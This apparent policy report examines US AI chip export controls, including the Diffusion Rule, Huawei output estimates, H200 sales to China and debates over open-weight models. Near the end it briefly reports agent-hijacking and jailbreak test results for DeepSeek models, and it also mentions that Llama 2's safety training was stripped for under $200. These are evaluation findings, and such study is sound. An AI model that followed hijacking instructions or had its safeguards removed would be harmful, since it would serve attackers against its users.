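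The Bureau's only explanation of the country quota was that it would let buyers develop "any AI models short of the frontier". But the quota seems large enough to go further. At a third of peak speed, 50,000 H100s in one cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 70 days, and elsewhere in the same rule the Bureau treated a model trained with that much computation as dangerous enough to need an export licence. A country would rarely put its whole quota into one cluster, so perhaps officials assumed that many buyers would share it, but they did not say so. They also did not explain why the quota stayed flat for three years while the ceilings rose eightfold.

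The quota was also the same for India, with 1.4 billion people, as for Iceland, with fewer than 400,000. A limit based on demand data would hardly have been the same for both. The three percentage limits on universal operators come with no data either, but they have the advantage that the government does not need to forecast anything, because the number of chips allowed depends on the company's own total.

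The Bureau asked for comments only when it published the finished rule, so they could not have supplied the missing figures beforehand. Export-control law exempted it from consulting first. The rule's docket eventually received 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Because of the same exemption, the Bureau did not have to estimate how many small businesses the rule would affect, although it had made such an estimate in its 2024 proposal on reporting training runs. The only estimate of volume in its explanation of the rule is that companies would file 800 more forms.

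The Bureau also named sources for only some of its claims. For the dangers of AI, it cited the intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment and a Department of Homeland Security report by title and date. For the claim that more training compute makes models perform better, it referred only to evidence "compiled by leading AI researchers". It gave no source for its statement that developers were increasing their computing power severalfold each year.

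### A model threshold that would move by itself

A model's weights are its trained parameters, and someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. The Bureau required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. It took this threshold from Biden's 2023 order. It justified the threshold by arguing that controls on weaker models would achieve nothing, because those models were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

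Companies based in the United States or an allied country could still move their own weights to any country that was not under embargo, as long as they stored them securely. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence to almost everyone else. The control also covered models trained abroad if the developer had used chips made with American technology. Customers could still use closed models over the internet, since that does not give them the weights.

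The Bureau exempted models with published weights. It judged that their benefits to small companies and researchers outweighed the risks for the time being, and it observed that no open-weight model was known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. This left it with a practical problem. If someone published a model as good as a controlled one, spies would have no reason to steal the controlled one, and the licence would only burden its developer. So the Bureau tied the limit to the best published model. The calculation has four steps:

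1. Find the most advanced model whose weights anyone can download.
2. Measure its ability with an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models.
3. Work out how many operations it takes to train a model that scores as well.
4. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company published a model and matching its score took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would then no longer have needed a licence, even though no official had amended the rule. A release could only raise the limit, never take it below 10²⁶, because the calculation only adds exemptions. Changing the set of benchmarks could have lowered a raised limit again.

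The Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same idea to published models that companies trained further. Such a model stayed exempt if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations (about as many as GPT-4's whole training run) or a quarter of the number from step 3, whichever was higher. This allowance would have started to rise once matching the best open model took more than 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

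The Biden order, the state laws and the EU's AI Act all leave changes to a threshold to officials or legislators. Under the Diffusion Rule, a model's release would have changed the law's reach on the same day. This required someone to do the measuring, and the rule gave that work to several parties. A developer could classify its own model, and could rely on guidance that the Bureau would publish on its website or on a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a body within the Commerce Department that tested advanced models. A developer that wanted certainty could ask the Bureau for a ruling.

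The Bureau did not name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them. An open model may match the best closed ones at mathematics but trail them at programming, so a developer classifying its own model would have had reason to prefer the mathematics tests. Step 3 is harder still, because test scores don't measure the compute needed to achieve them. Epoch AI's estimates of compute from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With that error, a limit that should be 3 × 10²⁶ could be estimated at anywhere from about 1.4 to 6.6 × 10²⁶.

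The Bureau also described the exemption in two ways, which can give different results when developers become more efficient. In its explanation, it promised to exempt closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. The legal text exempts models trained with fewer operations than it takes to match the best open one. On 20 January 2025, a week after the Bureau released the rule, DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model that it had reportedly trained with modest computing power. Such a model shows that a high score takes fewer operations than people had thought, so under the legal text the limit would stay at 10²⁶. Under the explanation, every closed model that R1 could beat would be exempt, however much compute its developer had used.

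The formula therefore responded to large open models but not to efficient ones, although an efficient open model makes licensing weaker closed models just as pointless. The Bureau had promised, in general terms, to consider better measures of capability than compute as they became available. Neither agency is known to have published a technical opinion before the rescission, so it is unclear how the calculation would have worked in practice.

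### Whether the quotas would have mattered

Most countries would very likely never have reached the quota. By SemiAnalysis's figures, a cluster of 50,000 H100s needs about 75 megawatts of power. At around $30,000 per chip, a common estimate at the time, the chips alone would cost $1.5 billion. Few countries in the middle group had buyers on that scale. Those that did could have asked for a doubled quota, invited in a universal operator or helped a local company obtain national status. Small orders would not have counted toward the quota.

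Critics had a few fast-growing markets in mind and usually cited Malaysia, where foreign companies were building data centres very quickly. World supply was also growing fast. Epoch AI later estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, so a quota of 50,000 was about a third of one per cent of the total. Any country whose ordinary buyers wanted more than that share would have run out of quota with up to two years left.

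How much the rule would have hurt Malaysia depends on who was building data centres there. A large American cloud company would not have reached the 7 per cent limit until long after the country's quota ran out. A local company without trusted status would have had to compete with other local buyers for the quota of 50,000 chips or go through a long application. Subsidiaries of Chinese companies could expect a refusal regardless of the quota, as before. The rule therefore favoured large American companies over local ones, which suited the aim of having AI run on American technology but would have been unwelcome to a government trying to build its own industry.

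Objections to the rule's assumptions seem more serious than objections to the number. A quota protects an American lead only if buyers cannot get comparable chips elsewhere; otherwise, it drives them to competitors. The Bureau of Industry and Security asserted that nobody could train a model above 10²⁶ operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. Both statements were reasonable in January 2025, but the bureau's explanation contains no estimate of how many chips Chinese or other suppliers could offer the middle group by 2027, the figure on which the policy's success most depended.

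American companies made a commercial version of the same argument. *The Parting Blow* (2025), a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reported that many in the technology industry had warned that the rule would disrupt and harm them, and that the Bureau went ahead anyway. Their warnings deserve some skepticism because they wanted to sell more chips, but they also had the best information about foreign orders. The Bureau published nothing that would let a reader check either side's claims.

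The Bureau planned to publish a running table of each country's chip purchases against its quota, and its information page already had a place for one, dated 15 January 2025. Within a year or so, the table would have helped test the dispute by showing which countries were close to their quotas. It would also have been the first official public record of advanced chip sales by country.

The design is graded *supporting*, entirely because of the ceilings for national operators. Estimates determined the size of those ceilings, and a higher but credible growth rate would have doubled the last of them. Confidence is moderate, because the only evidence is the Bureau's own description of an unpublished analysis. Officials wanted to ration chips because they feared theft and diversion and wanted leading developers to keep their largest clusters in safe places, and no estimate of cluster size would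 have settled whether to ration them. No underlying data are known for the country quota or the percentage limits, which on their own would be graded "cannot be determined".

### The rescission

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Bureau promised a formal notice in the Federal Register and a later replacement rule, and told its enforcement staff not to apply the existing rule in the meantime. The government added the rescission to its regulatory agenda, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) now lists the rule as defunct.

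The Bureau gave three reasons, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. It supported none of these reasons with a figure for chip demand, the sales companies expected to lose, or the number of countries likely to reach their quota.

The Bureau probably had not weighed the public comments as a whole, because the comment period was still open when it made the announcement. It also could not have learned from experience with the quotas, since companies did not yet have to apply for the licences that would have used them up.

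The rule would probably have been rescinded even with different figures. Governments objected to being in the second group at all, and a quota of 200,000 chips would still have left Poland below Germany. It would also have spared companies little of the paperwork. Companies may have shown officials private forecasts of lost sales that influenced the decision, as Nvidia may have done before the 2023 rewrite. The public record gives no way to check this, so the grade for the rescission is "cannot be determined", although everything the Bureau said in public suggests that data on chips played little or no part.

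## Selling H20 and H200 chips to China: estimates of Chinese supply, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to fall just outside the 2023 export limits. By December, the president had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast. Officials justified the change partly with an estimate of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei could make. In June they had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in 2025, but by December they reportedly expected it to make a few million in 2026.

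### The decisions and the shipments

The April requirement forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion in chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. That summer the administration reversed itself and cleared the H20 for sale, but the Chinese government did not want it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), Chris McGuire, a former American official, called the refusal a negotiating tactic to get better chips.

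On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and its American rival AMD the comparable MI325X, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent fee, according to a summary on JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with faster memory. Nvidia still could not sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the policy into law on 15 January 2026. It would now decide applications to send such chips to China case by case, whereas it had previously expected to refuse them all. The exporter had to show that American customers would not wait longer for chips, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that total exports of the chip stayed under a cap. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test each shipment.

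Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that Trump imposed the 25 per cent payment as an import duty on similar chips the day before the Bureau's rule, which does not include it. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, and because the laboratory must be in the United States, they have to enter the country on their way to China and so incur the duty.

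On 24 February, an enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that they had held off buying because of guidance from their own government. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments", according to South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*.

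Sales then picked up briefly. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200 and the H20. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

Two days after that announcement, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reported applications for 3.4 million chips and approvals for more than 879,000. The Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gave the exact number approved as 879,868, across 21 applications, as of 11 May.

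The Bureau had marked these approvals "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Deliveries were far lower. Sales of $2.4 billion come to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, a common estimate of the H100's price.

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* cited a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia earned from such sales in its best quarter. Either nobody had yet paid Nvidia for most of them, or the number is too high.

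### How analysts estimate Huawei's output

On 12 June 2025, Kessler told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend AI chips would be "at or below 200,000" in 2025, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. This was the only official estimate of Huawei's output, and he did not explain how the Bureau had worked it out.

Outside analysts start from the factory. A chipmaker cuts many dies from a silicon disc called a wafer, and the share of dies that work is the yield. Huawei's main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies together and needs several stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. So there are two limits, and the lower one determines the output:

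- chips from wafers = wafers × share used for Ascend × dies per wafer × yield ÷ 2
- chips from memory = memory stacks available ÷ stacks per chip

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), an article by SemiAnalysis, put the capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, which it considered conservative. Suppose that SMIC uses 5 per cent of them for Ascend chips, that each wafer holds 80 dies of this size, and that half the dies work. Those three numbers are only illustrations:

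- 45,000 × 12 = 540,000 wafers a year
- 5 per cent of 540,000 = 27,000 wafers
- 27,000 × 80 = 2.16 million dies
- half of 2.16 million = 1.08 million working dies
- 1.08 million ÷ 2 = 540,000 chips

TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported that the Japanese bank Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30 per cent. At that yield, the estimate would fall to 324,000 chips. If SMIC used 10 per cent of its wafers for Ascend instead of 5 per cent, the estimate would double. Only SMIC and Huawei know the real share and yield, so careful analysts' estimates can easily differ by several hundred thousand chips.

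Memory probably limits Chinese supply more than chip production does. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. If SMIC produced the 540,000 chips in the example, Huawei could finish only about half of them with Chinese memory.

Huawei also had stockpiles. Chinese companies bought about 11.4 million stacks of this memory from the Korean company Samsung before the United States restricted exports of it to China in December 2024, according to Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report*. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, by ordering through a shell company. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* calculated that these dies were enough for 800,000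 of the older single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. The number of chips Huawei finishes in a year therefore depends partly on how fast it uses these stockpiles.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Analysts disagree about the inputs and also count different things. SemiAnalysis is the source of three different numbers for 2025: as many as 1.5 million dies, 805,000 chips, and 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* gave the 805,000 as a projection of units for the year, while Design & Reuse gave it as the number Huawei could make if it had enough memory.

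SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, carried a report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all its models. McGuire deliberately assumed higher production than most analysts expected. Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026 in his middle scenario and two million in his high scenario.

| Who | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
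| Kessler, Commerce Department | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | capacity, all Ascend chips |
| SemiAnalysis, in McGuire's summary | 2025 | 200,000 to 300,000 | finished chips |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, in McGuire's summary | 2025 | 300,000 to 400,000 | AI chips |
| Mizuho | 2025 | 700,000 | shipments of three Ascend models |
| SemiAnalysis | 2026 | 250,000 to 300,000 | 910C, with Chinese memory only |
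| Huawei's reported plan | 2026 | 600,000 | 910C |
| McGuire's two scenarios | 2026 | 1 million and 2 million | AI chips |
| White House officials | 2026 | "a few million" | 910C |

The White House figure comes from Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), which attributed it to an unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. The figure is hard to reconcile with the supply of memory. Three million 910C chips would need more than 20 million memory stacks. Even if Huawei and others had used none of the Samsung stockpile, it and CXMT's projected output would total 13.4 million stacks, enough for fewer than 2 million chips.

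Epoch AI also allowed for stockpiles, slower kinds of memory and smuggled memory stacks, and still estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, Epoch AI expected the figure to be about 1 per cent through 2028.

Officials may have had intelligence that outsiders lacked. The number may also have changed as it passed from analysts to policymakers to a journalist. A forecast of 2 or 3 million dies would have been high but not absurd, and someone who mistook dies for chips would have doubled the estimate of Huawei's output.

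### Smuggled chips and DeepSeek

A country's chip stock depends on imports as well as production, and nobody has a good count of the illegal imports. American politicians most often cite the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 December 2025 that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips". His source was a press report from two days earlier. His letter contains no estimate of how many chips DeepSeek held, legal or smuggled.

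The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described a later study of open-weight models by Chinese developers. The study found numerical patterns in the published weights that suggested training on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. Such patterns can show that a developer used banned chips, but they may not show how many, since a model trained on 2,000 could carry the same patterns as one trained on 20,000. The developer may also have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

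Moolenaar's letter did include a figure for total stocks. He wrote that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, citing an Epoch AI analysis from June 2025. That analysis covered only clusters that researchers could identify, and buyers of smuggled chips have a strong incentive to hide theirs, so China's true share was probably higher than the data showed, by an unknown amount.

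### Opposite conclusions from the same figure

According to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025), Kessler used the estimate of 200,000 Huawei AI chips in 2025 to answer lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground. At the same hearing, he warned them not to take "a false sense of security" from it, because China was spending heavily and catching up quickly.

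Opponents of selling the H200 argue that low Chinese output proves the controls are working. They say Huawei cannot make enough good chips without the best manufacturing equipment and foreign memory, and that selling American chips would give its customers what it cannot supply. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Moolenaar added that Huawei's 910C was evidence of weakness, since an analysis firm had found that TSMC and two Korean companies made its critical parts.

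The case for selling starts from the fact that Chinese developers will buy chips from somebody. Most of them write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and moving to Huawei's would take a lot of work. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. On this view, Huawei's low output means that it has not yet taken the market, and every sale Nvidia makes now leaves Huawei with less money to spend on better chips. Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) described the administration's aim as challenging Huawei in its home market.

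Supporters of the sales could argue for them with either estimate. If Huawei made 200,000 chips, they could say that China was a market worth keeping. If it made a few million, they could say that the controls no longer denied China much and only cost American companies sales. McGuire's argument also depended little on the estimate, because even in his high scenario Huawei produced only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

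The underlying disagreement is whether an H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to China's supply. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, as McGuire believed, the American chips add to China's total and take little revenue from Huawei. Low output makes this more likely, so the independent estimates support the opponents on this point. Supporters can answer that software habits matter more in the long run than one year's revenue, but that argument is weaker in a country where the government influences what companies buy. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reported pressure on Chinese buyers to meet up to 80 per cent of demand from domestic suppliers.

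Supporters and opponents of the sales also both expected China to buy the chips. On 12 December, four days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser and a supporter of the sales, complained that China was "rejecting our chips." Nvidia sold about 80,000 in the best quarter, so the sales neither closed China's gap in computing power nor locked its developers into Nvidia's products.

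### What else moved the decisions

The public record contains no estimate of Chinese supply for the April 2025 licence requirement, so its grade is "cannot be determined". The reversal that summer came only weeks after Kessler's testimony, and no official is known to have presented a new estimate in between. Press reports tied the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare earths, metals used to make magnets. A change in the supply figures is therefore an unlikely cause, but the government published no analysis, so the reversal's grade is also "cannot be determined".

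Much more is known about the H200 decision. According to Bloomberg's source, officials considered everything from selling China no AI chips to flooding the market with them. They gave weight to a comparison between complete systems, in which Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72. The comparison was accurate but didn't account for the number of chips in each system. Huawei's uses 384, about five times as many as Nvidia's 72, so a country short of chips cannot build many of them. Kessler's figure of 200,000 chips would have been enough for about 520 Huawei systems in 2025.

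The other reported causes of the decision were strong. Huang had lobbied for months and met Trump a few days before the announcement. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Trump presented the decision as an agreement with President Xi Jinping. The government also stood to gain revenue. Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion, 25% of which would be $12.5 billion, although 25% of Nvidia's actual sales there in the best quarter was at most $600 million.

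The best evidence that the estimate mattered is the word of Bloomberg's source, who had a reason to give a national-security explanation for a decision that many in Congress saw as a favour to Nvidia. Officials also chose the highest figure in circulation over several lower ones, including Huawei's own reported plan. They had already approved sales despite a low estimate, clearing the H20 weeks after telling Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 chips, though the H20 is a much weaker chip than the H200.

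The grade for the Huawei estimate is *decorative*, with low confidence. Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the analysis behind the decision. If such an analysis exists and predates Huang's visit, the grade should probably rise to *supporting*. The H200's lag of about 18 months behind Nvidia's best chips may have had more effect than the estimate on the form of the decision, because officials wanted American customers to keep a lead of that length.

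Later events also suggest that supply estimates were not driving policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported that Trump had three times approved action against suspected chip diversion, but that Lutnick, who reportedly feared a trade war, held it up. On 16 November 2026, the administration tightened the rules by restricting Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, in response to a scandal over Megaspeed. Investigators suspected the Singapore company of diverting Nvidia chips, and it denies wrongdoing.

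### The 50 per cent cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to US customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. The limit therefore depends directly on shipment data. The legal text counts computing power in TPP and the Bureau's summary counts units, but the result is the same for a single model of chip.

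The Bureau wrote that it wanted to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. It did not explain why it set the cap at half, and it cited no estimate of Chinese output, although officials had reportedly relied on one a month earlier. The cap does not depend on how many chips Huawei makes. The rule's only forecast is that companies would file about 100 more licence applications a year.

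The limits on the chips also follow products that already existed. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The 2023 limits did not include memory speed. AMD advertises the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 20,900, so officials presumably started from that chip and rounded up.

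If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could export up to 500,000 to China, and another 100,000 American sales would raise that cap to 550,000. The cap can only rise, because the Bureau counts all shipments since the chip's launch. Unused licences, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad don't count towards it.

Nobody outside Nvidia and the government knows the figure for American shipments. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips through October 2025, which is an upper bound because it includes H100s. Even if all 4 million had been H200s in American data centres, the cap would have been 2 million. McGuire's scenario of 3 million exports in 2026, published before the rule, would therefore have been illegal under it. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by an industry vendor, put the cap at 900,000, which implies 1.8 million American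 shipments, but this is best treated as a rough guess.

Introl's figure is close to the 879,868 chips that the Bureau had approved by May, and the cap may explain why the Bureau approved only about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. But the match could be a coincidence, because the approvals include AMD's chips, which have a separate cap. The pattern of approvals also suggests that the Bureau considered factors besides the cap. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they requested, while Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it requested.

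To show that it is within the cap, the seller reports how many units it has shipped in the United States and supplies evidence that its exports will stay under half that number. The Bureau promises to confirm "relevant elements" of this "using any methods it deems appropriate". The independent laboratory checks a sample of each batch for speed and memory. It does not have to count the chips, although they all pass through the United States on their way to China and could be counted there.

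American shipments are harder to verify than exports. Nvidia sells many chips through companies that build them into servers, and it may not know where a server ends up. A chip that an American cloud company buys in Texas and installs in Ireland should not count as an American shipment. Sellers benefit from overcounting, because every 100,000 chips wrongly included add 50,000 to the cap. The Bureau could check a seller's figures against records from the seller's largest customers, but it has not published a procedure for this.

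The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* reported on testimony by Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer. According to a congressional summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions for the chip sales in early 2026, and Nvidia passed on edits from Alibaba and ByteDance. It is unclear whether officials accepted any of the edits or whether any concerned the cap.

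The grade for the cap is *supporting*. Trump had already set the direction of the policy in December, and the rule ties the number of chips a company may export to the number of American shipments, so the limit changes automatically when that number does. Confidence is high because this mechanism is in the legal text. So far the cap has probably not stopped a shipment. Judging by its sales, Nvidia had delivered little more than 100,000 H200s to Chinese customers when it ended deliveries in November 2026, and the Chinese government's reluctance to let the chips in had restricted the trade far more than the American limit.

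## Deciding whether to restrict open-weight models

Limits on chip exports make it harder for a foreign developer to train a large model, but they matter less if the developer can download one. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, adapt it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back. The United States government examined open-weight models in 2024, 2025 and 2026 and did not restrict them. Each time, officials could draw on figures about model releases, especially estimates of how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

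### The 2024 recommendation

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which also set the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, told the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and to advise him on their risks, benefits and possible regulation. The department's agency for telecommunications and internet policy, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), published questions in the Federal Register in February 2024 and received 332 comments. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published on 30 July 2024, NTIA recommended monitoring the models while preparing to act, after comparing this approach with restricting weights and with accepting or promoting openness.

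The agency counted only what it called marginal risks. To qualify, a risk had to meet three conditions:

- It is greater for open models than for closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
- It comes from future models, over and above those that developers have already published.

The last condition applies because a new restriction cannot recall weights already released. NTIA wrote that risks meeting all three conditions were "difficult to assess based on current evidence".

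The size limit from Biden's order did not cover some of the clearest harm, because people were already using small open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Size was also a poor guide to ability, since Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several benchmarks.

On weapons, NTIA wrote that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help than the internet did, though in an endnote it cited AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a possible counterexample. On cyberattacks, it reported that criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details, but it could not tell how much an open model added to the free hacking tools criminals already had. The evidence on safeguards was firmer, because researchers had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2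 for less than $200.

NTIA put the estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones in an endnote. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared the best open and closed models on benchmarks and estimated the lag at about a year and a half. The company Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which publishes open models, calculated that open models took 28 months to approach GPT-2 but only eight to ten months to match GPT-3.5.

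Part of the disagreement comes from which closed model the open models are compared with. The open models in Stability AI's example caught up with GPT-3.5 after OpenAI had released GPT-4, so they matched a closed model that was no longer the best. Meta told NTIA that nobody could give a general estimate of how long open models take to catch up. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking the developers, though it acknowledged that they might not answer.

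### Whether missing evidence decided the outcome

NTIA concluded that the evidence was "not sufficient" to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be warranted. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, summarised this as "insufficient evidence to justify restrictions", leaving out the second half of the finding.

If nobody knows whether publishing weights does more harm than good, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case. NTIA put the burden on those who wanted restrictions, writing that restrictions "should require significant evidence of risk". It did not ask for similar evidence that a model was safe to publish. It described its advice as consistent with longstanding government support for wide access to digital technology, and in its press release NTIA (2024) wrote of "embracing openness". Critics can therefore argue that the burden of proof was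 a policy choice that came before the evidence, and that any shortage of data was bound to favour publication.

NTIA's own account of the evidence strengthens this argument. The agency acknowledged that tests of published models reveal little about future ones, and that proof of danger might emerge only after developers had released the dangerous models. A restriction would then come too late for those models. The required evidence was therefore least likely to exist before a release, when it would have been most useful.

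NTIA had reasons for not restricting open weights, though. Restrictions would have made it harder for researchers to study these models, which would have slowed the collection of evidence. Foreign developers could have kept releasing their own weights. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights, as some courts have found for software. These are good arguments against a broad ban, but it is still an open question who should bear the burden of proof, because officials cannot undo a mistaken release the way they can lift a mistaken restriction.

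Different estimates of the lag would probably not have changed NTIA's advice. A six-month lag would have made monitoring more urgent than an eighteen-month one, but NTIA's argument depended only on open models catching up "within months or years". Evidence of harm mattered more, because a study showing that an open model gave amateurs substantial help with a weapon would have met NTIA's condition for considering restrictions. But NTIA had found no such effect in the models of mid-2024, and few informed people would have expected a study to show a large one.

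The grade for the 2024 recommendation is *supporting*, with moderate confidence. The preference for openness came first, but uncertainty about the risks shaped the advice, because it also led NTIA to reject simply accepting or promoting open models.

### What the government was supposed to monitor

NTIA wanted officials to monitor closed models for early warning of what open models would soon be able to do. It wanted them to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it, and to compare how fast closed and open models were improving on complex tasks. Officials would also choose indicators, set thresholds and prepare responses for each specific risk.

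An appendix illustrated this with a grid for weapons. One axis was the expertise a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and the other was the difficulty of buying the materials. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon using materials from an unregulated specialist supplier, the government would consider restricting either certain weights or the materials. If the supplier was heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. NTIA also wrote that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

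The government did some of the monitoring, but under Trump and with a different emphasis. After revoking Biden's order, Trump used his AI Action Plan to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's renamed AI Safety Institute, to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI tested several DeepSeek models in 2025. That November it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American models. It tested another DeepSeek model in April 2026 and a newer Kimi model in July.

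These tests cover part of what NTIA asked for. They compare Chinese models with American ones, which is roughly the same as comparing open models with closed ones as long as the best open models are Chinese. If an American company published the strongest open model, a chart comparing the two countries would not show it. No agency seems to have published the other half of the plan, the thresholds and the responses tied to them.

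### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, an updated R1 and V3.1. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 to reach a similar level of performance.

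The differences in security were much larger. In simulations, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. When tested with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, the same model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. These figures are most useful to a company that wants to run DeepSeek's model unchanged, and less informative about determined attackers, who can remove the safeguards from any open model, including gpt-oss.

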